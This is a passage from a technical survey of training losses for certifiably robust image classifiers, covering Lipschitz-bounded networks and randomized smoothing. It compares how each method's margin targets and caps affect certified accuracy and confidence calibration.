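$$\ell_{\text{EMMA}} = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{k \neq y} e^{-(m_k - r_k L_k)}\Big), \qquad r_k = \min\Big(r,\; \max\big(0,\; m_k/L_k\big)\Big)$$

When a rival class beats the correct class, $r_k$ is zero and the rival's term is the same as in ordinary cross-entropy. Between a radius of zero and the target, $r_k$ equals the radius already achieved, so the rival counts as tied with the correct class. With one rival, the loss then stays at log 2, but its slope is 0.5 because backpropagation treats $r_k$ as a constant. Otherwise, the rival's logit would cancel out and receive no gradient. Beyond the target, the loss becomes robust cross-entropy and its slope declines,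 which shifts the emphasis to inputs that still need a certificate.

EMMA also covers all rival classes at once, while GloRo concentrates on the closest one. Hu and colleagues found that in the first 100 epochs on Tiny-ImageNet, the closest rival changed from one epoch to the next for over 30% of the images, so each training step could undo part of the previous one. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the figure was about 10%. EMMA's gains fit this explanation because they were larger on the datasets with more classes. Compared with a GloRo variant in their own architecture, EMMA raised certified accuracy at 36/255 from 66.2% to 66.3% on CIFAR-10, from 37.3% to 37.8% on CIFAR-100 and from 28.8% to 30.3% on Tiny-ImageNet. These results favour summing over the rivals in a hinge loss with many classes.

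### Logit annealing

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, reject the uncapped reward. A Lipschitz-bounded network has limited capacity, they argue, so effort spent on inputs with ample margins comes at the expense of the others. They keep Prach and Lampert's offset and temperature and multiply the loss by a factor that shrinks as the correct class's probability grows:

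$$\ell_{\text{LA}} = -T\,(1-p_y)^{\beta} \log p_y$$

Here $p_y$ is the softmax probability after the offset and temperature are applied. The usual settings are T = 0.75, ξ = 2 and β = 5. The table shows how strongly each loss acts on the margin over a single rival.

| Margin | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| With certificate regularization, γ = 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.12 |
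| Offset and temperature only | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| Logit annealing | 1.14 | 0.75 | 0.07 | 0.0004 |
| Hinge with target 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Logit annealing behaves much like a hinge loss. Its gradient is about three times as large as cross-entropy's below a margin of 1, and nearly zero at a margin of 3.

If two images with different labels are a distance D apart and the network classifies both correctly, their certified radii can add up to at most D, because no point can have two predictions. With L = 1, the two margins therefore add up to at most √2 D, so they cannot grow indefinitely, unlike confidence in an unconstrained network.

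Lai and colleagues support the argument with a theorem about the ramp loss, which is 1 for a misclassified input, falls linearly as the margin grows, and is 0 from a margin of τ. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of n training examples, the average ramp loss in training satisfies

$$\hat{R}_\tau \;\ge\; P_e - 2\,\mathfrak{R} - 3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

$P_e$ is the error rate on new inputs, and $\mathfrak{R}$, the Rademacher complexity, measures how well the available functions can fit random labels. A network that cannot fit random labels cannot do much better on training data than on new data. If it misclassifies half of the new images, many training images must have margins below τ.

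To connect this with Lipschitz networks, they bound the complexity by L/τ times the average length of the input vectors. That bound is far too loose to prove a limit in practice. A uniformly grey colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has a length of 27.7, so the bound is around 28 for L = τ = 1. The complexity of a loss between 0 and 1 cannot exceed 1. The theorem also concerns an average and does not establish that a larger margin on one image causes another image to lose its certificate.

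The measured margins are better evidence. No training image exceeded a margin of 2.0, even when Lai and colleagues increased the reward in certificate regularization. On CIFAR-100, the median certified radius was 0.258 with cross-entropy, 0.275 with certificate regularization and 0.284 with logit annealing. The variance of the radii was 0.073, 0.100 and 0.080, respectively. Certificate regularization, whose reward is uncapped, therefore spread the radii out more than annealing did and had a slightly smaller median.

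The next table compares the three losses on the same ten-layer network, again in percent.

| Data | Loss | Clean accuracy | Certified, 36/255 | Certified, 72/255 | Certified, 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Cross-entropy | 77.5 | 62.1 | 44.8 | 29.2 |
| | Logit annealing | 76.9 | 63.4 | 47.2 | 32.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | Cross-entropy | 48.5 | 34.1 | 22.6 | 14.4 |
| | Certificate regularization | 48.4 | 34.7 | 23.6 | 15.4 |
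| | Logit annealing | 48.6 | 35.4 | 24.5 | 16.1 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Cross-entropy | 38.0 | 26.3 | 17.0 | 10.3 |
| | Certificate regularization | 38.5 | 27.1 | 17.8 | 11.7 |
| | Logit annealing | 39.4 | 28.1 | 18.2 | 11.6 |

Annealing beats certificate regularization by up to one point, except at the largest radius on Tiny-ImageNet. But these comparisons lack a control with β = 0, so they do not isolate the annealing factor from the offset and temperature, which alone strengthen the pull on small margins. Lai and colleagues tested β = 1, 3, 5 and 7 on CIFAR-100. Stronger annealing steadily lowered certified accuracy at 108/255 from 17.2% to 16.1%, raised clean accuracy from 48.6% to 49.0%, and had almost no effect on certified accuracy at 36/255.

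Their larger networks show a similar trade-off on CIFAR-10. Adding logit annealing to a medium-sized network raised clean accuracy from 80.5% to 81.2% and certified accuracy at 36/255 from 68.9% to 69.7%, but lowered certified accuracy at 108/255 from 42.7% to 40.7%. On ImageNet, annealing improved every figure, raising clean accuracy from 48.8% to 49.3% and certified accuracy at 108/255 from 17.5% to 19.6%. That fits the capacity argument, because a network is more likely to run short of capacity on a thousand classes than on ten. A designer who mainly needs large radii on easy data may still do better with a larger target or an uncapped reward.

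### Capacity and confidence as separate reasons for a cap

Lai and colleagues limit the reward to save capacity, whereas Zügner and Günnemann did so to prevent false certainty. These aims can require opposite changes. Suppose a network with L = 1 and a hundred classes gives an image a margin of 2 over every rival. The certified radius is 1.41, ten times the usual benchmark, so a designer concerned about capacity would not try to increase the margin further. But the softmax confidence is only 7%. If such predictions are usually right, the network is severely underconfident, and its logits should be larger.

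Multiplying the logits by a constant after training can raise confidence without changing any certified radius. This rescaling cannot move margin from an image with plenty to one that lacks a certificate, so a cap meant to save capacity has to act during training. The cap is best set as a distance, because a distance means the same thing at any logit scale. But it limits confidence only if the logit scale is also fixed. For example, the CLL network with a constant of 709 had a target radius, but its raw logits could still correspond to near-certainty for an input that barely met the benchmark.

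## When the hinge loss fails to train, and how to tell

A target margin in logits corresponds to the same certified radius throughout training only if the network's Lipschitz constant stays the same. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets*, examined networks whose constant starts in the hundreds and ends at 1. The plain hinge loss trained them badly, and lowering the target margin made the results worse.

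### Networks built from distances

Each unit of an L-infinity distance network stores a point w and outputs the largest difference between any coordinate of w and the same coordinate of its input, plus a constant:

$$u(x) = \max_i |x_i - w_i| + b$$

With w = (0.2, 0.9), x = (0.5, 0.7) and b = 0, the differences are 0.3 and 0.2, so the output is 0.3. If an attacker shifts every coordinate by at most ε, the output changes by at most ε, regardless of the number of layers. The attacker can therefore lower the correct class's logit by at most ε and raise a rival's by at most ε, so a margin above 2ε certifies that the prediction will not change. The corresponding factor for Euclidean distance was √2, and Brau and colleagues give a general formula that covers both cases. On CIFAR-10 the usual ε is 8/255 per pixel value, so the margin has to exceed 16/255.

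Such networks can in principle certify every training image. Zhang and colleagues prove this by constructing one that computes the distance from the input to the nearest training image of each class. CIFAR-10 images with different labels differ by at least 54/255 in some pixel value, so this network has a margin of at least 54/255 on every training image. However, with six layers it needs up to about 16,000 units per layer, while the networks in the experiments had 5,120. The proof therefore suggests that poor results come from the training, but it does not establish this for the smaller networks tested.

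### The failed experiment

An earlier paper from the same group trained the networks with a plain hinge loss on m, the margin over the closest rival. The target M was 80/255, five times what a certificate requires. The resulting network reached 56.80% clean accuracy and 33.30% certified accuracy on test images. Zhang and colleagues repeated the training and found that only 1.62% of the training images had reached the target. Even with 4,000 passes through the data, the share stayed below 2.5%.

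Lowering the target reduced certified accuracy on test images, and targets below about 48/255 reduced it on the training images too. If training had failed because the target was too high, lowering it would have raised accuracy instead.

### Why a lower target made training worse

When almost every image's margin is below the target M, the maximum in the hinge loss has no effect, and the average loss is approximately M minus the average margin. Its gradient no longer depends on M, and raising any image's margin by a given amount lowers the loss equally. Suppose two images both have margins of 20/255, so both have certificates at ε = 8/255. If training then changes the margins to 60/255 and −20/255, the second image loses its certificate and is misclassified, but with M = 80/255 the average loss stays at 60/255. With M = 24/255, the average loss would rise from 4/255 to 22/255.

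A lower target should therefore help. Zhang and colleagues trace its failure to a smoothing step in the training. The maximum in each unit passes a gradient only through the coordinate with the largest difference, so most weights would get no signal. Training therefore starts with a smoother distance,

$$u_p(x) = \Big(\sum_i |x_i - w_i|^p\Big)^{1/p} + b$$

with p = 8, and gradually raises p to 1,000, where the formula is close to the maximum. But a smoothed unit can change faster than its inputs. If all 5,120 inputs move by the same amount, the output of a unit with p = 8 can move 2.9 times as far. Over six layers, these factors multiply to a Lipschitz bound of 568.

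The true constant is smaller, but still large. Zhang and colleagues set p back to 8 in a trained network and searched for the steepest change near each test image. The steepest change averaged 123.5 across images, with a maximum of 168.4. With a constant of 120, a margin of 80/255 protects against changes of only 0.33/255 per pixel value, and a margin of 24/255 protects against only 0.1/255. An image can reach zero hinge loss while it is practically on the decision boundary, and the lower the target margin, the earlier the loss reaches zero.

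The margins then shrink as p rises. In the 4,000-pass run, the share of images above the target dropped sharply at that point and did not recover during the rest of the smoothing schedule. Zhang and colleagues think the gradients had become too sparse by then to complete the training that the early phase had left unfinished. If they are right, the old target had to be so high because much of the margin would later be lost.

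One could also divide the margin by the current Lipschitz constant, as Losch and colleagues do in their calibrated loss. Zhang and colleagues did not test this.

### Cross-entropy early, a clipped hinge late

Their own solution combines two losses:

$$\ell = \lambda\,\ell_{\text{CE}}(s z) \;+\; \min\big(1,\; \max(0,\; 1 - m/M)\big)$$

The first term is clean cross-entropy on the logits z multiplied by a learned scale s. It always rewards a larger margin, so it keeps training the network in the early phase, when reaching a fixed target means little. The scale is needed because a distance network cannot enlarge its own logits. If all nine other classes trail by 48/255, the unscaled softmax gives the correct class a probability of 12%, and reaching 90% would take a scale of about 23. Zhang and colleagues note that removing s after training would not affect any prediction, although it would drastically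 change the confidence.

The second term is a hinge loss clipped at both ends. It is 0 once the margin reaches M and stays at 1 for every misclassified image, however negative its margin. Only images with margins between 0 and M receive a gradient from this term. Zhang and colleagues leave misclassified images to cross-entropy because they are unlikely to gain a certificate late in training. The clipped loss also resembles certified accuracy more closely, because a misclassified image counts as one failure no matter how wrong the prediction is.

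Clean cross-entropy is added to the hinge, as in the objective for graph networks, but here its weight λ decreases as p rises. The table gives values along the schedule for ε = 8/255. The Lipschitz bound is computed with the same formula that gave 568.

| Passes through the data | p | Lipschitz bound | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 8 | 568 | 0.1 |
| 388 | 27 | 6.7 | 0.027 |
| 675 | 89 | 1.8 | 0.007 |
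| 1,250 | 1,000 | 1.05 | 0.0005 |
| 1,251–1,300 | ∞ | 1 | 0 |

Most of the tightening happens in the first quarter of the ramp. In the last 50 passes, only the clipped hinge is left, and nothing rewards a margin above M.

With the same architecture, certified accuracy at 8/255 rose from 33.30% to 40.06%, while clean accuracy fell from 56.80% to 54.30%. At 16/255, certified accuracy rose more, from 19.28% to 29.04%, but clean accuracy fell by 6.6 points. At 2/255, certified accuracy rose by 3.2 points with no loss of clean accuracy. Longer training explains little of the improvement, since the new loss still reached 39.61% with 800 passes instead of 1,300.

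### What the ablations establish

Zhang and colleagues compared five losses at 8/255, each with its own best settings:

| Loss | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain hinge, M = 80/255 | 56.80% | 33.30% |
| Cross-entropy | 55.58% | 33.23% |
| Cross-entropy with an offset of 32/255 | 53.37% | 34.91% |
| Cross-entropy and clipped hinge, fixed λ = 0.02 | 53.51% | 39.24% |
| Cross-entropy and clipped hinge, fading λ | 54.30% | 40.06% |

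Cross-entropy alone did no better than the plain hinge, so stronger gradients early in training aren't enough. The large gain came from adding the clipped hinge to cross-entropy. But no run paired cross-entropy with an unclipped hinge, so the table doesn't show how much of the gain is due to clipping.

Fading λ added only 0.8 points, but it made the results much less sensitive to the choice of λ. With a fixed λ of 0.005, the median clean accuracy of five runs was 47.5%, with a standard deviation of 5 points. With λ = 0, the network stayed at 10%, chance level for ten classes, because an untrained network misclassifies most images and the clipped hinge gives those images no gradient. With fading weights, all 20 combinations of starting and final λ that Zhang and colleagues tried gave more than 39%.

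The new loss also changed how the target behaves:

| Target M | 24/255 | 32/255 | 40/255 | 48/255 | 64/255 | 80/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified test accuracy | 35.2% | 38.5% | 39.6% | 40.1% | 39.1% | 38.3% |

At the old target of 80/255, the new loss was 5 points better than the plain hinge, so the lower target explains only a small part of the improvement. On the training images, the best target was now close to 16/255, the minimum for a certificate, and the highest certified accuracy was 10 points above the plain hinge's best. Test accuracy peaked at a target three times that minimum, so the extra margin apparently helps on new images.

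A later experiment raises some doubt about how easily others can reproduce the result. Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models*, trained an L-infinity distance network on CIFAR-10 for 800 passes and got 34.25% certified accuracy and 57.34% clean accuracy. Both are close to the plain hinge's results, so their training settings may have differed from those described here.

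### Certified accuracy at 8/255 since then

The 40.06% from 2021 is still close to the best published figures. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* lists 40.39% for SortNet, a later design from *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) with a Lipschitz constant of 1. The best ReLU network in that comparison, from June 2026, reaches 35.84%. Its loss combines robust cross-entropy on interval bounds with a term that matches the probabilities of an adversarially trained teacher, which gives the margins in that term a finite target. The other ReLU methods listed reach between 35.2% and 35.6%. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* leaves this setting out of one comparison because Lipschitz methods have been the "unquestioned state-of-the-art" there.

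Altstidl and colleagues raised SortNet to 41.78% by adding 10 million images from a generative model. Results at this radius have thus improved by less than two percentage points since 2021.

The advantage holds only for large changes of this type. At 2/255, the best ReLU network has a certified accuracy of 65.08%, against 56.94% for SortNet and 54.12% for the distance network. A small Lipschitz constant for Euclidean distance does not ensure robustness to per-pixel changes. When Lai and colleagues attacked one of their networks with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value, its accuracy fell to 21.0%, although its certified accuracy was 70.6% at a Euclidean radius of 36/255.

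### Signs of failed training

Low certified accuracy on test images can come from the loss, the bounds or a lack of data. Four measurements on the training set help distinguish these causes. In the table, "Inference" marks a sign that follows from how the losses work but that none of these studies tested as a diagnostic.

| Measurement | Warning sign | Likely cause | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of inputs at zero loss | Only a few percent at the end of training | The hinge is rewarding the average margin | Zhang and colleagues |
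| | A sharp drop as the Lipschitz constant tightens | Early margins were large in logits but not in distance | Zhang and colleagues |
| Distribution of certified margins | The average rises while fewer inputs exceed 2ε | Easy inputs are gaining at the expense of others | Inference |
| Hinge gradient relative to clean gradient | Near zero while many inputs are misclassified | The clipped hinge has too few inputs to act on | Inference |
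| Training certified accuracy | Falls when the target is lowered | The optimization is failing | Zhang and colleagues |
| | High, but far above the test figure | Overfitting | Inference |

The share of examples at zero loss should be compared with what is achievable. The closest pair of CIFAR-10 images with different labels is 54/255 apart, so their margins in a distance network can add up to at most 108/255. They therefore cannot both reach a target of 80/255, but this limit hardly explains a share of 1.62%. If the Lipschitz constant changes during training, the share should also be computed under the final constraint, here with the true maximum instead of p = 8, because a high early share can be misleading.

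Zhang and colleagues plot the shares of training images with margins below 0, between 0 and M, and above M. Adding a line at 2ε would show how many images have certificates. Running an attack on the inputs without certificates also helps. The plain hinge network withstood an attack on 37.46% of test images and had certificates for 33.30%, so loose bounds could explain at most about 4 points of its low certified accuracy. If the gap were much wider, tighter bounds would be worth trying before changing the loss.

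To compare the gradients, one can backpropagate the hinge and the weighted clean term separately on the same batch and divide the norms of the two gradients. Zhang and colleagues did not measure this ratio. The nearest evidence is their runs with a fixed λ, in which too little cross-entropy made training unstable and too much reduced certified accuracy. At the start of their schedule, the hinge pushes an image with a margin between 0 and 48/255 at least 53 times as hard as cross-entropy does, but does not push other images at all. The ratio for a batch therefore depends mainly on how many images are in that range, so no single value is right.

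When certified accuracy is much higher on the training set than on the test set, more data may help more than a different loss. Altstidl and colleagues found that the gap between a model's training and test accuracy was a good predictor of how much the model would gain from generated images. Without dropout, SortNet's certified accuracy rose from 37.44% to 41.41% when 10 million generated images were added and the number of training passes stayed the same.

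## Capping the certified radius in randomized smoothing

In Lipschitz-bounded networks, a certificate comes from a logit margin and a known constant. Randomized smoothing needs neither, because its certified radius R depends only on the noise level σ and on how the votes on the noisy copies of the input divide. With two classes, the formula for the radius simplifies to

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$$

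where $p_A$ is the winning class's share of the votes and $\Phi^{-1}$ is again the inverse of the normal distribution function. At σ = 0.5, an agreement of 90% among the noisy copies gives a radius of 0.64, 99% gives 1.16 and 99.9% gives 1.55.

Cohen and colleagues prove the formula by finding the most fragile classifier that would produce the same votes, which has a flat decision boundary. If 90% of the noisy copies fall on the "cat" side, the boundary is 1.28 standard deviations from the photograph, or 0.64 when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. An attacker who moves the photograph that far straight toward the boundary places it on the boundary, where "cat" gets only half the votes. A larger certificate therefore requires more agreement among the votes.

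Agreement is the share of noisy copies that get the most common label, not the probability that this label is right. If the network mistakes a fox for a dog, it may still label 99% of the noisy copies "dog". Agreement also differs from the network's softmax confidence. A network could label every noisy copy "dog" with 51% confidence, which is full agreement, or split its labels evenly between "dog" and "fox" with 99% confidence each time.

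In practice, the vote shares are estimates, so the usual procedure replaces the observed agreement with a lower confidence bound and issues a certificate only if that bound exceeds one half. With more than two classes, a photograph with 45% of the votes for "cat" and 20% for the runner-up would still have a radius of 0.18 at σ = 0.5, but *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) warns that bounding both shares at once takes extra care. With the standard 100,000 noisy copies and an error risk of 0.1%, even a unanimous vote gives a lower bound of only 99.993%. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) puts the resulting ceiling on the radius at about 3.8σ, whatever the network. *RRISE* (2026) instead trains a second network to predict the vote shares directly, then uses a one-time calibration step to turn the predictions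 into radii that hold with high probability.

### A hinge on the radius

Networks trained only on clean images classify noisy copies poorly, so training for smoothing normally adds noise to the images and minimizes cross-entropy. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) still counts this dependence among the method's two main limitations, along with the cost of sampling. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2020), in *MACER*, add a hinge on the certified radius itself:

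$$\ell = -\log \bar{p}_y \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbf{1}[\text{correct}]\,\max\!\Big(0,\; \frac{\gamma\sigma}{2} - R\Big)$$

Here $\bar{p}_y$ is the probability of the correct class, averaged over the noisy copies, and λ sets the trade-off between robustness and accuracy. The hinge reaches zero at a radius of γσ/2. It applies only to inputs that the smoothed classifier gets right, so it never makes a wrong prediction more robust.

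The votes can't guide training directly, because a small change in the weights usually leaves the count unchanged. Zhai and colleagues replace each vote with the softmax probabilities and prove that the same radius formula holds for their average. To bring the probabilities closer to votes, they multiply the logits by 16 inside the hinge, so the radius computed there can be large even when ordinary confidence is modest. For example, with two classes and a logit margin of 0.65 on every noisy copy, the ordinary softmax gives a confidence of 66%, but the hinge at its default setting is already zero. Any further push to increase the margin comes from the cross-entropy term.

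### What the cap protects against

Zhai and colleagues introduce the cap to avoid exploding gradients, because the inverse normal function becomes extremely steep near a probability of 1. The table shows the radius and its slopes for σ = 0.5 and two classes, with the same margin on every noisy copy and no multiplication by 16.

| Averaged probability | 50% | 90% | 99% | 99.9% | 99.997% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
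| Certified radius | 0 | 0.64 | 1.16 | 1.55 | 2.00 |
| Radius gained per unit of probability | 1.25 | 2.85 | 18.8 | 148 | 3,740 |
| Radius gained per unit of logit margin | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Cross-entropy lost per unit of logit margin | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.00003 |

As the probability approaches 1, the radius's slope with respect to it grows without bound, but the probability hardly responds to the logits there, so the two effects nearly cancel, as the third row shows. The remaining danger is that a computer can round the probability to exactly 1, which makes the radius infinite and its gradient meaningless.

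The last two rows matter more for confidence. Cross-entropy soon stops increasing the logits in practice, whereas a reward for the radius still has more than a third of its initial strength at a probability of 99.997%. Without a cap, this reward would enlarge the logits far more strongly than cross-entropy does.

The default cap is too high to prevent this. Zhai and colleagues set γ = 8, which puts the target radius at 4σ and, with two classes, the required probability at 99.997%. That is about the largest radius that 100,000 noisy copies can certify. They also tried other caps on CIFAR-10. For σ = 0.5, the results in percent were:

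| γ | Target radius | Certified, radius 0 | Certified, 0.5 | Certified, 1.0 | Certified, 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 70 | 49 | 23 | 6 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 68 | 53 | 34 | 15 |
| 8 | 2.0 | 60 | 50 | 38 | 23 |
| 12 | 3.0 | 56 | 48 | 38 | 26 |
| 16 | 4.0 | 57 | 47 | 34 | 24 |

(Certified accuracy at radius 0 is slightly stricter than clean accuracy, because the correct class must provably get more than half the votes.)

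A low cap preserves accuracy on clean images but lowers certified accuracy at larger radii. The target should exceed the radius the designer cares about, since a target of 1.0 gave the best certified accuracy at 0.5. The L-infinity distance networks likewise did best with a target well above the minimum. Raising the cap beyond γ = 8 makes little difference except to lower accuracy at small radii.

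Lowering γ to keep agreement modest means giving up large certificates, because agreement and radius measure the same quantity on different scales. In a Lipschitz-bounded network, however, a designer can shrink the logits and keep every certificate.

### Overconfident neighbours

Jeong, Park and colleagues (2021), in *SmoothMix*, investigated what keeps certificates small. For a smoothed CIFAR-10 classifier with σ = 0.5, they searched around each test image for the input that most reduced the vote for the correct class. On the clean images, the correct class got 66% of the votes on average and the strongest wrong class got 24%. The wrong class's share rose to 60% at a distance of 2 and 82% at a distance of 5. The classifier was thus more consistent on these artificial inputs than on the clean images, even though some of the artificial inputs seemed to show no recognizable object.

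Jeong and colleagues argue that such inputs occupy an unnecessarily large certified region near the photograph and so limit the photograph's own radius. This can't be literally true at a distance of 5. At σ = 0.5, an agreement of 82% gives a radius of only 0.46, and even two radii at the ceiling of 1.9 add up to only 3.8. The effect must come from how the network generalizes between the two points, or from inputs much closer to the photograph.

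Their remedy starts with a few attack steps away from the image x, with no fixed limit on the distance, to an input $\tilde{x}$. It then trains on mixtures of the two:

$$x_{\text{mix}} = (1-\lambda)\,x + \lambda\,\tilde{x}, \qquad y_{\text{mix}} = (1-\lambda)\,\hat{F}(x) + \frac{\lambda}{C}$$

Here $\hat{F}(x)$ is the classifier's current averaged prediction, C is the number of classes, and λ is drawn at random between 0 and ½. The further the mixture is from x, the closer its target is to equal probabilities for all classes. Jeong and colleagues limit λ to ½ because $\tilde{x}$ sometimes still shows the original class.

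If the classifier gives "cat" 90% at x and there are ten classes, the target for "cat" falls steadily to 50% at the midpoint, where no other class has more than 10%. This target rules out near-certainty between the two inputs, which gives the loss a finite best margin, and it also pushes the decision boundary past the midpoint. An improvement in certified accuracy could come from either effect.

### Different losses for easy and hard images

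In *Confidence-aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness*, Jeong, Kim and Shin (2022) then made the training objective depend on each image's current agreement. They observed that some images cannot reach full agreement, because strong noise destroys what distinguishes them. Forcing the network to label every noisy copy of such an image correctly would make it memorize the noise.

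The method draws four noisy copies of each image and measures the fraction that the network classifies correctly. It then draws K from a binomial distribution with that success rate and minimizes cross-entropy only on the K copies with the lowest loss, or on one copy if K is zero. An image with two correct copies out of four therefore stays at roughly that fraction. If K is four, the method adds a second loss. It searches around the four noise patterns for the most harmful one and pulls the prediction there toward a soft target, which is the averaged prediction of a network trained beforehand.

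The soft target works somewhat like a cap. If it assigns 95% to "cat" and both losses act with equal weight on the same noisy copy, their sum is lowest when the model gives "cat" a probability of 97.5%. Cross-entropy alone would have no finite optimum. Jeong and colleagues prefer soft targets to hard labels because soft targets bound the log-probabilities and let the predictions vary less between noisy copies.

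*Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (2024) applies the same selection to systems that remove the noise before classifying. It fine-tunes the classifier only on denoised images that still show what the original image showed.

### Certified accuracy by radius

The table compares the methods on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, as evaluated in the two papers from Jeong's group. Figures are percentages of the full test set.

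| Training | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise and cross-entropy only | 65.7 | 42.8 | 22.0 | 8.3 |
| MACER | 64.2 | 49.9 | 34.8 | 20.2 |
| SmoothMix | 65.0 | 49.2 | 34.5 | 23.5 |
| SmoothMix with a one-step attack | 61.8 | 49.5 | 37.2 | 25.7 |
| Confidence-aware training | 62.3 | 50.5 | 38.5 | 27.1 |

The one-step attack replaces the clean image in the ordinary part of the loss with a slightly attacked one. MACER's figures at radii up to 1.0 are 2 to 3 points lower here than in its own paper, so small differences between rows mean little. The gains over plain noise training are much too large for such a discrepancy to explain.

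SmoothMix gives the clearest sign that moderating confidence need not reduce accuracy. At σ = 0.25, it raised certified accuracy from 25.1% to 46.7% at a radius of 0.75, and from 76.6% to 77.1% at radius 0. The weight on the mixture loss, which pulls predictions toward equal probabilities, also matters. On handwritten digits with σ = 1, plain noise training reached a certified accuracy of 10.9% at a radius of 2.5 and 96.3% at radius 0. Adding the mixture loss with a weight of 1 changed these to 23.9% and 95.5%, and a weight of 5 changed them to 28.9% and 93.7%.

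On ImageNet with σ = 1, confidence-aware training and plain noise training both had 44% certified accuracy at radius 0. At radius 2, confidence-aware training raised certified accuracy from 19% to 27%. SmoothMix had 40% at radius 0 and 26% at radius 2. The ImageNet evaluation used 500 images, so the one-point difference between confidence-aware training and SmoothMix at radius 2 is five images.

SmoothMix's full title describes its classifiers as "confidence-calibrated", but its main experiments don't report calibration error. The evidence for better calibration is a plot of how much of the adversarial input can be mixed into an image before the prediction changes, and this amount was larger after SmoothMix training. That measures the position of the decision boundary, and a classifier could improve on it while still being right only 70% of the time when 99% of its predictions on noisy copies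 of an image agree. The main experiments on confidence-aware training and MACER don't measure calibration either.

### Where agreement rose and where it fell

All three papers also rank methods by average certified radius, which counts each error as a radius of zero. Sun and colleagues show that this average can be misleading. Raising an image's agreement from 99% to 99.9% adds as much to it as raising another's from zero to about 76%. Suppose a test set is split evenly between two classes. At σ = 1 and with 100,000 noisy copies, a classifier that always gives the same answer has an average radius of about 1.9. One that gives the right answer on 90% of the noisy copies of every image has an average radius of about 1.3.

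Sun and colleagues then examined how the training methods affected individual CIFAR-10 images. Compared with plain noise training, the newer methods left more images with almost full agreement on the correct class, but also more with almost none. They did worse on images that were already hard. The gradients were consistent with this pattern. On average, an easy image's gradient was 0.45 times as large as a hard image's in plain noise training, but 4.28 times as large in confidence-aware training. This is partly intended, since confidence-aware training is designed to spare hard images, but Jeong and colleagues had presented that design as a way to protect accuracy on them.

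To test the explanation, Sun and colleagues modified plain noise training to discard hard images, sample easy ones more often and choose harmful noise for the easy ones. This gave the best average certified radius on CIFAR-10 at the time. They recommend reporting the whole distribution of agreement instead of the average radius.

These results show that the gains in certified accuracy at large radii, though real, came from higher agreement on easy images, as the radius formula requires. SmoothMix lowered confidence between an image and its adversarial counterpart. The drop in correct votes on hard images is not a sign of healthy caution. If the correct class gets almost no votes, a wrong class may be getting nearly all of them, in which case the classifier has a certified error.

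*Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (Jeong and Shin, 2023) explicitly separates errors with low agreement, which strong noise makes unavoidable, from errors with high agreement, which it calls overconfidence. Its system classifies with the strongest noise first and accepts the answer only if agreement exceeds a threshold. Otherwise it tries again with weaker noise, which allows smaller certificates but destroys less of the image. Low agreement is therefore useful because it triggers another attempt, whereas an overconfident error passes the threshold and is accepted.

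To reduce such errors, Jeong and Shin fine-tuned the denoising model to reconstruct an image consistently when the original is recoverable and to produce varied images otherwise, so that the votes scatter. In one example, the complete system raised clean accuracy from 30.6% to 72.5% and certified accuracy at a radius of 2 from 12.6% to 14.1%. Much of the gain in clean accuracy probably comes from switching to weaker noise, but this works only if agreement is low on images the classifier would get wrong.

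## Measuring calibration and correcting it without losing certificates

Jeong and Shin's system accepts an answer when the votes agree, which works only if high agreement usually means the answer is correct. A certificate can't show this, since certified predictions can be wrong. So an evaluation has to measure certificates and confidence separately, on the same network and test data.

### An order for the evaluation

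1. Fix the type and size of the allowed changes before training, and set aside some labeled data that serve neither for training nor for testing.
2. Report clean accuracy, certified accuracy and the certified share. The certified share minus the certified accuracy is the share of certified errors.
3. On clean test inputs, report the ECE, the negative log-likelihood and the Brier score, before and after temperature scaling.
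4. Repeat the calibration measurements while an attack raises or lowers confidence within the allowed changes.
5. Report how confident the network is in its certified errors, on clean inputs and under attack.

For the third step, *LiST* (Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues, 2026) adds a signed version of the ECE that leaves out the absolute values. The sum over bins then reduces to the mean confidence minus the accuracy. A classifier with a mean confidence of 88% and an accuracy of 80% gets +8 points, and a negative value means underconfidence.

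The fifth step matters to anyone who treats a certificate as a sign of quality. The earlier classifier had certificates for 75 of 100 photographs and classified 60 of those 75 correctly, an accuracy of 80%. If its mean confidence on those 75 is 95%, it is overconfident by 15 percentage points on the predictions that look safest.

Two losses should be compared at the same certified accuracy, since otherwise a lower calibration error may only reflect a weaker defense. Emde and colleagues compare models that come within three percentage points of the best certified accuracy at each radius. Another option is to train each loss with several targets or weights, plot calibration error against certified accuracy, and compare the curves over the range of certified accuracy they share. Each loss should get the same number of tuning runs, as in Kaulen and colleagues' comparison.

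### Why a temperature leaves certificates alone

Temperature scaling divides all logits by one positive number T before the softmax. This shrinks every margin at every allowed input x′ by the same factor, so

$$\min_{x'} \frac{m_k(x')}{T} = \frac{1}{T}\,\min_{x'} m_k(x')$$

The worst-case margin keeps its sign and the highest logit stays the highest, so no prediction changes, and none gains or loses stability.

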